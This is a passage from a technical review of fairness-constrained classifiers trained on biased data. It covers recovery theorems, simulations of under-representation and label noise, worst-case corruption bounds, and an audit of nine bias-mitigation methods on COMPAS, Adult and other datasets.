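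| Constraint, measured on the training data | Qualified people missing more often than unqualified | Wrong labels only | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes: true positive rates don't change | Yes: true positive rates don't change | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes: neither rate changes | No: hidden positives inflate the false positive rate | No |
| Demographic parity | No: the measured acceptance rate falls | Yes: acceptance rates don't change | No |

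Equalized odds, the stricter rule, does worse here, though the distortion can be slight. In the successful example, the right classifier's measured false positive rate is 0.139 for the disadvantaged group and 0.111 for the advantaged one, so exact equalized odds excludes it. A rule that tolerated differences of up to 0.03 would allow it. With ν = 0.4 and nobody missing, the difference would be 0.117.

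The demographic parity row needs more explanation because the two papers' results conflict. Blum and Stangl dismiss parity because it excludes a perfect classifier in the noise-free example from the previous section, where half of each group is qualified and β_pos = 0.5. Sharma and Deshpande, however, prove necessary and sufficient conditions for recovery under parity. With δ = 0 and ν = 0, those conditions reduce to β_pos > 0 and β_neg > 0. Parity should therefore succeed in the example where Blum and Stangl show it fails.

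The appendix to Sharma and Deshpande's paper explains the conflict. Blum and Stangl calculate acceptance rates over the people remaining in the training data, while Sharma and Deshpande's proof averages over the original distribution of features. By that measure, the perfect classifier accepts half of each group and so satisfies the fairness constraint.

Blum and Stangl's answer applies to a learner that has only the training data. Suppose the disadvantaged group in their example has 1,000 members, 500 of them qualified. The data contains 250 qualified and 500 unqualified people, and matching the other group's 50% acceptance rate requires accepting 375 of these 750. If the group is a minority, the learner makes the fewest errors by accepting all 250 qualified people and 125 unqualified ones. Among actual applicants, the classifier then accepts 62.5% of the disadvantaged group and 50% of the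 advantaged one, so a rule meant to equalise acceptance rates has made them unequal. An employer that kept every application could avoid this by measuring acceptance rates over all applicants, which doesn't require knowing who was qualified.

Label bias doesn't remove anyone, so the two measures coincide. Blum and Stangl's claim that parity has similar limitations under label bias seems to be wrong. With β_pos = β_neg = 1, Sharma and Deshpande's parity conditions become the same two inequalities as for equal opportunity. The example of 12,000 applicants also supports this. If ν = 0.4 and nobody is missing, the right classifier accepts a third of each group in the training data, so it satisfies parity. Rejecting everyone would avoid 40 apparent mistakes among the strong disadvantaged applicants but add 1,800 among the strong advantaged ones.

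The published version of Blum and Stangl's paper also considers calibration. A binary classifier is calibrated if the people it accepts are equally likely to be qualified in both groups, and the same holds for the people it rejects. They found that calibration can be worse than no constraint when qualified people are missing from the data. With δ = 0.2 and β_pos = 0.5, two thirds of the strong disadvantaged applicants in the data are qualified, compared with 80% of the strong advantaged applicants. Unconstrained training still finds the right classifier, which accepts strong applicants from both groups, because most of them are qualified. The calibration constraint excludes that classifier because the two rates differ. Reweighting the data, a pre-processing method, recovers from under-representation or label bias alone, but not always from both together.

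### Extensions to messier data

Sharma and Deshpande aim to relax the theorem's assumptions. They first prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, as Blum and Stangl had already noted. If either inequality fails, rejecting or accepting everyone looks better on the biased data than the right classifier does.

Their next result lets the noise rate vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds some δ below one half. The same inequalities, with δ as this upper limit, are then sufficient for recovery. This is more realistic, since some applicants are easier to judge than others. But the result requires the right classifier to satisfy equal opportunity, and the conditions they list don't quite ensure that. Suppose half of each group is strong, and the noise rate is 0.1 in one group and 0.2 in the other. Both base rates are 50% and the right classifier accepts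 half of each group, but its true positive rates are 0.9 and 0.8. It is safer to treat equal true positive rates as a separate assumption.

To handle borderline applicants, they consider classifiers that can abstain, for example by passing a case to a human. Each abstention incurs a penalty, now denoted δ, which the designer chooses. The best such classifier abstains when q is between δ and 1 − δ. They prove that equal opportunity training on biased data gives the same decision as this abstaining classifier wherever the latter makes one. This is true for any distribution of applicants, provided that the inequalities hold and the abstaining classifier is itself fair.

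The proof doesn't support such a general claim, because one step assumes that nobody has a q between δ and 1 − δ. The extension was meant to cover those people, and they can make the result fail. Suppose δ = 0.2 and many advantaged applicants have q = 0.75. Accepting them reduces training error and raises the advantaged group's true positive rate. If the disadvantaged group is small and has no such borderline members, matching that rate with the least training error can mean accepting some of its applicants with q = 0.2, whom the abstaining classifier would reject.

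A further extension seeks the most accurate classifier in a restricted family, such as linear classifiers, which may not contain the Bayes optimal one. Sharma and Deshpande require this classifier to be fair and "ε-robust", meaning that it stays the most accurate member of the family under any small distortion of q, where ε limits the size of the distortion. This requirement removes the need for any assumption about the shape of the noise, but β_pos must be within a fraction ε of β_neg. In their illustration ε is 0.05, so qualified and unqualified people must go missing at nearly the same rate, though that rate can be close to 100%. The conditions are looser for wrong labels, allowing ν up to 0.25 when r = 0.2 and nobody is missing. The successful example above, where β_pos is a fifth of β_neg, would need an ε of at least 0.8.

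### Bias that repeats

An employer that retrains its classifier every year may add new bias to the old. Sharma and Deshpande model this by repeatedly applying the removals and relabellings to the same data. Several rounds have the same kind of effect on q as a single, stronger round.

From this they derive a limit on the number of rounds, t, after which recovery is still possible:

t < log K / log(1/β_neg), where K = (1 − 2δ)(1 − r)/((1 − δ)r) − δ/(1 − δ) + 2.

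Here β_neg is the lowest share of unqualified people that any round keeps. For r = 0.25, δ = 0.2 and β_neg = 0.8, K is 4 and the limit is 6.2, so recovery should be possible for up to six rounds.

This limit contradicts Sharma and Deshpande's own necessary and sufficient conditions. Suppose each round removes a fifth of the unqualified disadvantaged people and does nothing else. Ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, of them, the same as one round with β_neg = 0.107. The quantities that the two inequalities require to be positive are then 0.645 and 0.421, so the right classifier is still recoverable well past the supposed limit. The mistake seems to be that Sharma and Deshpande present a sufficient condition for recovery as a necessary one. Their proof replaces each term with its worst value over the permitted range of bias, which shows only that the condition is sufficient. Their guarantee therefore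 covers at most six rounds, but recovery may still be possible after that.

In this example there is no limit. However often the bias repeats, rejecting the 1,000 strong disadvantaged applicants avoids at most 1,000 apparent mistakes but adds 1,800 in the advantaged group. Accepting all the weak applicants has an even worse net effect. A real hiring process may behave differently, since each year's classifier affects who enters the next year's data. Sharma and Deshpande leave open the case where the bias depends on how the previous classifier performed.

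The assumption of unlimited data also matters more with every round. If each round removes or mislabels half of the remaining visible positives, only about one of the 1,200 qualified disadvantaged applicants is still in the data with the right label after ten rounds. The inequalities still hold, but the employer would be estimating the group's true positive rate from one person.

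## Does the recovery hold with limited data and other kinds of bias?

The recovery theorem assumes unlimited data, so Akpinar and colleagues ran simulations to see how much data is enough. When all the other assumptions held, a constrained classifier trained on 30,000 examples came close to the Bayes optimal one at every level of under-representation. With 300 examples, the constrained classifier often did no better than an unconstrained one.

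### How much data recovery needs

Each simulated person had three features, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. Each group had a fixed linear rule for who counted as strong. In the disadvantaged group, a person was strong if 0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ was above zero. The advantaged group's rule had different weights. The features had mean 0, so about half of each group was strong. The disadvantaged group made up a fifth of the population (r = 0.2), and 40% of labels did not match the rule (δ = 0.4).

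Akpinar and colleagues deleted some of the disadvantaged group's positive examples from the training data, then trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. They enforced equalized odds with grid search, which trains many versions with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and keeps the one that does best when the two are weighted equally. Equalized odds suits this test because removing positives distorts neither of the rates it compares. They repeated every run 50 times with new data.

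Their statement of the theorem leaves out the term −rδβ_neg from the reject-all inequality. Without it, the condition can never fail, because all the remaining terms are positive. In the previous section's example of a failed recovery, the left-hand side would be 0.13 instead of −0.07. The omission doesn't affect their simulations, which use r = 0.2 and δ = 0.4. With those values, the left-hand side of the correct inequality is 0.08 + 0.12β_pos, which is positive at any level of bias, and the accept-all inequality also holds.

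They measured agreement, the share of test cases on which the classifier makes the same decision as a reference classifier fitted to unbiased data. The middle column of this table follows from their set-up, and the last column gives their averages over all runs and levels of bias.

| Training examples | Disadvantaged positives left after removing 90% | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 3 | 0.837 |
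| 3,000 | about 30 | 0.942 |
| 30,000 | about 300 | 0.982 |

With 300 examples and 90% of the positives removed, agreement in the disadvantaged group was only about 64%, compared with about 50% for rejecting the whole group. Low agreement is expected here because the true positive rate that the constraint has to match is estimated from about three people.

The unconstrained classifier sometimes did better. With 300 examples, it was closer to the reference in many of the runs with little or moderate bias. With 3,000, it was closer on average when 20% or fewer of the positives were missing. The bar formula suggests why. Strong people have q = 0.6, and the bar passes 0.6 only when more than a third of the positives are missing. Below that point, a classifier with enough data makes the right decisions anyway, so the constraint has nothing to repair and adds noise of its own. (The one-third figure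 is only a guide, because the two groups share an intercept in this logistic regression, so it can't move one group's cut-off freely.)

Agreement also overstates performance when data is scarce, because the reference classifier learned from equally little data. The best possible accuracy in this simulation is 60%, and even classifiers trained on clean data fell well short of it with 300 examples. With 30,000 examples they nearly reached it, so the remaining disagreement of 1.8% has little effect on accuracy. Decisions that depart from the right rule are still correct 40% of the time, compared with 60% for those that follow it, so the error rate rises by about 0.018 × 0.2, or 0.4 percentage points.

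Akpinar and colleagues conclude that the theorem may not apply to many practical problems, which involve small datasets and modest bias. They add that most models in use have far more than seven parameters and would need even more data. But the experiment's noise rate, δ = 0.4, is severe. The number of labels needed to tell strong people from weak ones grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2δ)², so the same experiment with δ = 0.2 might need only a ninth as much data. The researchers didn't vary δ in this experiment.

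Repeating the test with post-processing gave very similar results. But this method needs the original classifier to accept at least one person and reject at least one in each group. With 300 examples, that condition failed in 5 of 50 runs when 90% of positives were missing and in 8 when 95% were.

### Relaxing the assumptions one at a time

Unequal base rates harmed the recovery most clearly. Akpinar and colleagues kept half of the disadvantaged group strong and varied the strong share of the advantaged group from 0 to 1, with 40% of the disadvantaged group's positives missing and 30,000 training examples. The constrained classifier matched the reference when the two shares were equal and differed more from it as the shares diverged. When 80% of the advantaged group was strong, agreement with the reference averaged 0.423 in the disadvantaged group.

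The Bayes optimal classifier's true positive rates are then 0.86 and 0.6, so the constraint excludes it. That explains why recovery fails but not why agreement fell below one half, since accepting everyone satisfies equalized odds and would have agreed about half the time. The grid search may be part of the reason, because it tries a limited set of trade-offs and its results varied widely between runs.

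Removing people from the whole disadvantaged group, as Ceccon and colleagues did, was much less harmful. Agreement within the group stayed above 0.9 for smaller removals and fell to 0.694 when 99% of the group was removed, which left only about 60 of its members in the training data.

Akpinar and colleagues next let the noise rate differ between groups, holding it at 0.4 for the advantaged group and varying it from 0 to 0.45 for the disadvantaged one. Agreement in the disadvantaged group fell as the two rates moved apart, even though that group had the cleaner labels over most of this range. When half of a group is strong, the right classifier's true positive rate on the training labels is one minus the noise rate. Noise rates of 0.1 and 0.4 therefore give true positive rates of 0.9 and 0.6, and this difference violates the constraint.

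Akpinar and colleagues call this label bias and report that the constraint can't recover from it. Blum and Stangl's result for wrong labels still holds, because it applies to equal opportunity with labels flipped on top of a noise rate that both groups share.

The results were most encouraging for measurement error in a feature. Akpinar and colleagues set x₁ to zero for a growing share of the disadvantaged group. The classifier's agreement with the right rule stayed above 0.95 for most amounts of missing data and dropped to 0.635 only when x₁ was missing for the entire group. That drop comes from losing x₁, which has by far the largest weight in this group's rule, and not from the constraint. The best rule based on x₂ and x₃ alone agrees with the right one 63.4% of the time, so the classifier did about as well as possible without x₁.

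Post-processing performed less well with missing features. Deleting information creates a small gap in the measured rates. Grid search can leave that gap in place to preserve accuracy, but post-processing has to close it exactly, and the resulting cut-offs worked poorly on clean data. A constraint that permits small violations may therefore be safer than an exact one when the employer doubts its data.

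No direct replication of these simulations seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest recent work, *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues (2025) simulated loan applications with 16 combinations of prejudice and under-representation. When classifiers had all the data at once, the equalized odds constraint ranked first for predictive performance in 14 of the 16 combinations. When data arrived in small batches, the constraint never ranked in the top two. But the classifiers predicted the simulated loan decisions, which already contained the prejudice, so these rankings don't measure recovery.

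### When parity raises accuracy on clean data

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested a different constraint, demographic parity. They generated artificial data in which true labels didn't depend on group, so base rates were equal, and then added bias. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, averaged over both classes. F1 combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives found. They also ran a version of the experiment on COMPAS defendant records, treating recorded reoffending as the truth.

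Wick and colleagues found that, under label bias, fairer classifiers were more accurate than an ordinary one when scored on the unbiased labels, and the difference grew as the bias increased. When the same classifiers were scored on the biased labels, fairness sometimes seemed to reduce their accuracy. Most researchers have only the biased labels, so this is a plausible source of the common belief that fairness and accuracy conflict.

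The benefit depends on the groups having equal base rates. They don't in the original COMPAS data, where parity reduced accuracy until the injected label bias was large enough. Parity then helped, presumably because the bias caused more distortion than the false assumption of equal base rates.

Wick and colleagues next fixed label bias at 20% and removed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positives. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. Two fair methods overcorrected, favouring the group and losing accuracy. These were an in-processing penalty on unequal acceptance rates and reweighing, which gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label.

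A third method stayed almost perfectly fair throughout. It used the same kind of penalty but calculated acceptance rates on a separate, unbiased, unlabeled set of people. An employer that had kept every application could do the same.

NeurIPS (2019) reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas, though they found its experimental validation lacking. *How to be fair?*, by Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), later supplied the missing theory. Label bias doesn't distort acceptance rates, so if the groups' base rates are equal, bringing their acceptance rates closer together moves the classifier towards the right one. When positives are missing from the data, the acceptance rates are distorted and forcing them to be equal overshoots, as in the previous section's parity example.

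Reweighing is harder to explain. Favier and colleagues show that it reverses the removal of positives, at least when the overall share of positives is unchanged. Suppose an employer has 3,000 advantaged and 1,000 disadvantaged applicants, half of each group qualified. With β_pos = 0.5, the data contains 250 qualified and 500 unqualified disadvantaged people. Reweighing multiplies these counts by 1.4 and 0.8, giving 350 and 400, so that both groups have the same weighted share of positives, 46.7%. The advantaged group's bar rises from 0.5 to 0.53, and the disadvantaged group's falls from 0.67 to 0.53, nearly back to the unbiased 0.5 without overshooting it.

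The experiments don't support this. Wick and colleagues saw reweighing overshoot, and in simulations by Favier and colleagues, it did worse against missing positives than they expected. Favier and colleagues suspect that the random forest (an average of many decision trees) they combined it with responds weakly to weights, but they offer no firm explanation.

Their simulations supported the rest of the theory. They tested adversarial debiasing, an in-processing method that trains a classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's predictions. Of the methods they compared, it handled label bias best, but it treated one group unfairly when positives were missing. Both sets of experiments concern parity, so the overshoot is not evidence against equal opportunity.

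Favier and colleagues also found that the data can sometimes rule out an explanation. In one of their examples, 71% of men and only 27% of women have a positive label. If label flips depend only on sex and true label, wrong labels alone can't have produced this gap from equal base rates, so either the base rates differ or something else is wrong with the data. Women with doctorates have positive labels two thirds of the time, so at most a third of women's true positives can have lost their labels. Restoring those labels would raise the women's share to at most 41%. The men's share can't be lower than 71%, because every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one.

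A fairness method may do no better than ordinary training. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) includes a test on face photographs of FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears during training. With label bias of 0.2, FairBatch was 80.3% accurate and ordinary training 84.8%. With label bias of 0.4, the figures were 72.1% and 77.0%. FairBatch's equalized odds gap was larger than ordinary training's at 0.2 (0.123 against 0.088) and about the same at 0.4.

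### Label errors in both directions

In Blum and Stangl's model, the only label errors are qualified people labeled negative. Wang and colleagues also allow unqualified people to be labeled positive, at a rate that depends on their group, and argue that fairness constraints can then harm everyone.

One of their examples has four types of applicant in each of two groups. Half of each group is qualified, and a quarter of the second group's labels are wrong. The best single rule with equal measured true positive rates accepts half of the applicants labelled positive in each group. Its actual true positive rates are 1/2 in the first group and 2/3 in the second, so the actual EOD is 0.17 even though the measured EOD is zero. The rule also rejects half of the first group's qualified applicants, although that group's labels are all correct.

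In another example, 70% of one group's unqualified members are wrongly labelled positive, and the constraint reduces accuracy in the other, correctly labelled group from 100% to 50%. This result depends on using one rule for both groups. With separate rules, the employer could keep 100% accuracy in the correctly labelled group and accept everyone in the other. Both true positive rates would then be 1, which satisfies the constraint.

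Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of label noise in the Adult census data. They flipped women's labels equally often in both directions, trained classifiers with an equalized odds constraint, and tested them on clean labels.

| Share of women's labels flipped | Accuracy | Largest gap in true or false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.8% | 0.5 points |
| 0.1 | 83.2% | 3.9 points |
| 0.2 | 82.1% | 3.8 points |
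| 0.3 | 81.4% | 7.2 points |
| 0.4 | 79.6% | 5.1 points |

Accuracy declined gradually, but unfairness rose mostly with the first 10% or so of wrong labels. Someone monitoring only the error rate would barely notice the increase in unfairness.

One proposed method corrects both the training objective and the fairness constraint using estimates of each group's label-noise rates. On the Adult dataset, with noise in both groups' labels, the two versions of this method cut the gap between groups from 8.4 points to between 1.2 and 1.7. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, one version widened the gap from 2.7 points to more than 11.

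The derivation behind the corrected constraint is doubtful. It assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the classifier's decision is unrelated to their true label. In the earlier hiring example with ν = 0.5, the formula gives a true positive rate of 0.41, but the actual rate is 0.6. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

### Worst-case errors

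All the data faults so far follow a pattern. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study corruption that need not follow one. In their model, an adversary who knows the true distribution and the learning algorithm controls a random share α of the training records and can replace them with anything.

They prove that for any algorithm there is a learning problem in which, with probability at least one half, the adversary increases both the error rate and the EOD, no matter how much data there is. If α is small, the error rate increases by at least α/(1 − α) and the EOD by at least α/(2(1 − α)P), where P is the share of the population that is both disadvantaged and qualified.

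For the employer with r = 0.25 and a base rate of 40%, P is 0.1. Corrupting 1% of records can add one percentage point to the error rate and 0.05 to the EOD. If the disadvantaged group were 5% of applicants, the same corruption could add 0.25 to the EOD. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that an adversary can leave accuracy at its optimum and still increase unfairness by nearly as much when the group is small.

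The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in a few rare cases. The adversary adds mirror images of those cases, after which the two populations produce identical training data. The algorithm must choose between two classifiers, each right for one population, and no amount of data can show which to choose.

The restriction to two classifiers matters a great deal. Konstantinov and Lampert acknowledge that an algorithm could always achieve perfect fairness if it were allowed to accept everyone or reject everyone. *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2023) allows randomized classifiers, which follow an ordinary classifier most of the time but, with some probability p, ignore it and accept the person with probability q. Small changes to p and q let the algorithm close an apparent gap between groups without switching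 to an entirely different rule.

How much this helps depends on the constraint:

| Constraint | Worst-case loss of accuracy with randomized classifiers |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | Can stay large even when α is small |

Under parity, the loss is of the same order as with no fairness constraint. An adversary who controls 1% of the records can shift a group's measured acceptance rate by up to 0.039 if the group is a quarter of the population, and by up to 0.168 if it is a twentieth. But correcting the smaller group's rate affects fewer people for a shift of the same size, so decisions change for roughly 1% of the population in both cases.

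Equal opportunity is more fragile. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them disadvantaged, and 40% of each group is qualified. The features show only whether an applicant is strong or weak, and there is no noise, so all strong applicants are qualified and no weak ones are. The adversary replaces 100 records with invented disadvantaged applicants who look weak but are labelled "qualified". The perfect classifier now has a measured true positive rate of about 0.8 in the disadvantaged group and 1 in the other. To equalise the rates, the algorithm can accept all the disadvantaged applicants, making about 600 real mistakes, or reject a fifth of the qualified advantaged ones, making about 720. Corrupting 1% of the data therefore lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points.

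These results don't contradict the recovery theorem, because the damage depends on both the number of errors and where they fall. At the earlier rough estimate of ν = 0.08 for large American employers, label errors would alter only 0.8% of training records if r = 0.25 and 40% of applicants were qualified. Under Blum and Stangl's assumptions, an equal opportunity constraint completely neutralises errors of this kind, but in Konstantinov and Lampert's setting, an adversary controlling the same number of records could raise the EOD by 0.04.

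Real hiring records probably fall between these extremes, since recruiters' mistakes are neither random within a group nor designed to defeat an algorithm. Blum and colleagues suggest studying an adversary of intermediate strength. They prove only that a good randomized classifier exists and do not address how much data an algorithm would need to find it.

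## How do error rate and unfairness move as the bias grows?

Sharma and colleagues injected rising amounts of bias into five datasets and measured the effect on nine fairness methods. They found that reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient stayed stable as the bias grew. Many of the others became both less accurate and less fair than an ordinary logistic regression trained on the original data. The evidence of stability is clearest for exponentiated gradient. It is weaker for reweighing, because on one dataset its unfairness varied more than that of a classifier with no fairness method.

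### How the audit worked

Four of the datasets are standard in fairness research and the fifth is artificial.

| Dataset | People | Positive label | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,000 | Income above $50,000 | Women and men |
| Bank | 41,000 | Customer takes a term deposit | Aged 25 or under, and over 25 |
| COMPAS | 6,000 | Defendant does not reoffend | African American and white |
| Credit | 1,000 | Good credit risk | Women and men |
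| Synthetic | 20,000 | Artificial | Artificial |

Sharma and colleagues varied β_pos and β_neg from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 100 combinations of missing positives and missing negatives. In separate runs, they varied ν from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They therefore trained each method on 110 versions of each training set. They repeated everything five times and scored every classifier on test data with no injected bias.

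Most of the methods came from AI Fairness 360, an open-source toolkit. Grid search is a variant of exponentiated gradient, so one could also count eight methods.

| Method | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Pre-processing | Gives more weight to under-represented combinations of group and label |
| Adaptive reweighing | Pre-processing | Adjusts the weights repeatedly to meet a fairness condition |
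| Exponentiated gradient | In-processing | Mixes several classifiers at random under a fairness constraint |
| Grid search | In-processing | Picks a single classifier under the same constraint |
| Prejudice remover | In-processing | Adds a penalty for discrimination to the training objective |
| GerryFair | In-processing | Seeks fairness across many overlapping subgroups |
| Reject option | Post-processing | Changes uncertain predictions in the disadvantaged group's favour |
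| Equalized odds post-processing | Post-processing | Changes some predictions at random to equalise both rates |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Post-processing | Works similarly, but tries to keep the scores calibrated |

Each method needs an underlying classifier. Sharma and colleagues used logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), both of which base their decisions on a weighted sum of features. Prejudice remover and GerryFair work only with logistic regression. The full design has 49,500 training runs, including those for the two classifiers without a fairness method.

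The audit switches between two measures of unfairness. Its tables give the EOD, while most of its plots show the equalized odds gap, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. The caption for Adult labels its plot EOD, and the discussion of the COMPAS plot uses "EOD" where the caption says equalized odds. The mix-up probably doesn't affect the broad conclusions. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen et al., 2022), the changes that fairness methods made to the two measures had a correlation of 0.906, and the correlation was positive in all 56 combinations of task and model. That study didn't inject any bias, however, and wrong labels distort false positive rates differently from true positive rates.

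### Four regions around an ordinary classifier

To judge whether a method keeps its place, Sharma and colleagues plot error rate against unfairness and draw two lines through the point for a plain logistic regression trained on the original data. The lines divide the plot into four accuracy-unfairness regions:

| | Lower error rate than the reference | Higher error rate than the reference |
|---|---|---|
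| Less unfair | Better on both | Fairer but less accurate |
| More unfair | More accurate but less fair | Worse on both |

If the classifier in the first hiring example were the reference, the lines would be at an error rate of 16% and an EOD of 0.2. A method with an error rate of 18% and an EOD of 0.05 would count as fairer but less accurate.

With no injected bias, most methods were in that region. A few were less fair than plain logistic regression even then, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to how the data was prepared. As they added bias, many methods moved into the region that is worse on both error rate and unfairness. On COMPAS, the results for prejudice remover moved so far that they fell outside the plot.

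Error rate and unfairness tended to change little for reweighing, adaptive reweighing and exponentiated gradient as the bias grew. Sharma and colleagues report this for missing positives, missing negatives and wrong labels, on COMPAS and the other datasets. For wrong labels, they give only plots of the equalized odds gap (or EOD, for Adult), with no table of averages.

### What the averages show

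The tables cover the 100 combinations of β_pos and β_neg. They appear in readable form in Sharma (2026), *On Recovering Fair and Accurate Classifiers with Imperfect Distributions*, a doctoral thesis that includes the audit as part of a chapter. The figures below are for logistic regression. Each is the average over the 100 combinations, followed by the standard deviation, so a small second number means the result changed little as the bias varied.

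| Method | COMPAS error rate | COMPAS EOD | Adult error rate | Adult EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.324 ± 0.011 | 0.126 ± 0.024 | 0.156 ± 0.003 | 0.134 ± 0.111 |
| Reweighing | 0.327 ± 0.006 | 0.123 ± 0.037 | 0.160 ± 0.001 | 0.109 ± 0.020 |
| Adaptive reweighing | 0.390 ± 0.014 | 0.018 ± 0.009 | 0.156 ± 0.001 | 0.019 ± 0.011 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.333 ± 0.009 | 0.029 ± 0.022 | 0.166 ± 0.002 | 0.016 ± 0.008 |
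| Grid search | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.163 ± 0.096 | 0.156 ± 0.005 | 0.169 ± 0.131 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.654 ± 0.024 | 0.246 ± 0.118 | 0.156 ± 0.005 | 0.172 ± 0.135 |
| GerryFair | 0.410 ± 0.037 | 0.097 ± 0.082 | 0.412 ± 0.287 | 0.064 ± 0.087 |
| Reject option | 0.415 ± 0.019 | 0.038 ± 0.019 | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.027 ± 0.018 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.370 ± 0.012 | 0.044 ± 0.021 | 0.184 ± 0.013 | 0.038 ± 0.020 |
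| Calibrated equalized odds | 0.343 ± 0.022 | 0.171 ± 0.092 | 0.183 ± 0.034 | 0.088 ± 0.063 |

For most methods, EOD varied far more than the error rate. The clearest case is plain logistic regression on Adult, where the standard deviation was 0.111 for EOD and 0.003 for the error rate. The error rate covers everyone, but the added errors fall mainly on the disadvantaged group's positives, who may be a small share of the population. In the hiring example, if the classifier starts rejecting every disadvantaged applicant, it makes 820 mistakes instead of 640. The error rate rises from 16% to 20.5%, while the EOD rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

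Exponentiated gradient performed best. Its average EOD was between 0.016 and 0.030 on all five datasets, compared with 0.103 to 0.206 for plain logistic regression, and its standard deviation never exceeded 0.022. Its average error rate was at most one percentage point higher than plain logistic regression's. It was somewhat less reliable with an SVM as the base classifier. On Credit, it then had an error rate of 0.261 ± 0.044, compared with 0.235 ± 0.011 for the plain SVM.

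Adaptive reweighing was equally fair on COMPAS and Adult, but it lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on COMPAS and not at all on Adult. It was not stable on the synthetic data, where its EOD was 0.086 ± 0.079.

Reweighing kept its error rate steady, but on COMPAS it barely improved fairness. Compared with plain logistic regression, it lowered the average EOD only from 0.126 to 0.123 and raised the standard deviation from 0.024 to 0.037. The same happened with an SVM. On the other four datasets, reweighing reduced both the average EOD and its spread, most of all on Credit, where the EOD fell from 0.103 ± 0.110 to 0.018 ± 0.009. It is therefore fair to call reweighing stable across the five datasets overall, but not for the EOD on COMPAS, the dataset that the paper presents in its main text.

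Grid search did badly even though it uses the same kind of constraint as exponentiated gradient. On Adult, the standard deviation of its EOD was 0.131, about 16 times that of exponentiated gradient. Some of the erratic results in Akpinar and colleagues' recovery simulations may therefore come from grid search rather than the constraint.

The table gives prejudice remover an error rate of 0.654 on COMPAS, which is worse than random guessing and probably a mistake. Reversing every prediction would give 0.346, close to the other methods, so the likely cause is a mix-up over which label counts as positive. The size of the EOD would stay at 0.246, so the method would still be unfair on this dataset. But the plot showing its very high error rate is weak evidence of how it responds to bias.

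Sharma and colleagues also remark that plain logistic regression stayed relatively stable and was often fairer than many of the fair methods. Its error rates were relatively stable, but its EOD had a standard deviation above 0.1 on Adult, Credit and the synthetic data. It was fairer than grid search and prejudice remover on most datasets.

### Stable but poor

A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly stable. Its EOD is zero and its error rate depends only on the test data, so injected bias changes neither. In the version of COMPAS that Chen and colleagues used, 54.5% of defendants did not reoffend, so predicting "will not reoffend" for everybody gives an error rate of 0.455. Reject option's error rate on COMPAS is 0.415, which is not much better, but it would rank well on stability alone because its EOD and standard deviations are low.

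Two of the best EOD figures in the audit may come from classifiers that give nearly everyone the same prediction. With an SVM on Bank, grid search had an average EOD of 0.003, and its acceptance rates differed between groups by only 0.002. A classifier that predicts "no" for nearly everyone would produce such figures with a low error rate, because few customers take a term deposit (12.7% in the smaller version of the dataset used by Chen and colleagues). On Credit, grid search with an SVM had an EOD of 0.021 and an error rate of 0.291. Approving everybody would give an error rate of 0.30, since 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks.

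*Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides a useful test for this. It replaces a random share of an ordinary classifier's predictions with the most common label. As that share grows, both groups' true positive rates move towards the same value, which makes the classifier fairer. This method is deliberately crude, so any serious method should do better.

In the hiring example, the most common label is "unqualified". Replacing a random half of the predictions with "reject" halves the true positive rates to 0.4 and 0.3, which cuts the EOD from 0.2 to 0.1. The error rate rises to 28%, halfway between the classifier's 16% and the 40% from rejecting everyone. A fairness method that reaches an EOD of 0.1 is therefore useful if its error rate is 20%, but not if it is 30%, because random replacement achieves the same EOD with fewer errors.

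Fairea thus splits the "fairer but less accurate" region in two, a good trade-off and a poor one, which makes five regions in all. Applying it to the COMPAS averages gives the following, with plain logistic regression trained on the same biased data as the starting point:

| Method | EOD | Error rate | Error rate of blind replacement at the same EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.029 | 0.333 | 0.425 |
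| Adaptive reweighing | 0.018 | 0.390 | 0.436 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 0.044 | 0.370 | 0.409 |
| Reweighing | 0.123 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| Reject option | 0.038 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| GerryFair | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.354 |

On COMPAS, reject option did no better than blindly replacing 70% of logistic regression's predictions with "will not reoffend". Reweighing also only matched blind replacement, though only because it changed so little. GerryFair did much worse than blind replacement. On Adult, reject option did better than blind replacement, with an error rate of 0.199 compared with the roughly 0.230 that blind replacement would need to be equally fair.

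### The choice of reference line

The audit's lines stay fixed as the bias grows because they come from a classifier trained on the original data. This makes it harder for a fairness method to keep its position relative to them. Suppose bias raises the error rate of an employer's ordinary classifier from 16% to 19% and its EOD from 0.2 to 0.4, while a fair method trained on the same biased data has an error rate of 17% and an EOD of 0.25. The fair method is worse on both measures than the audit's lines, but better on both than the ordinary classifier the employer could actually train.

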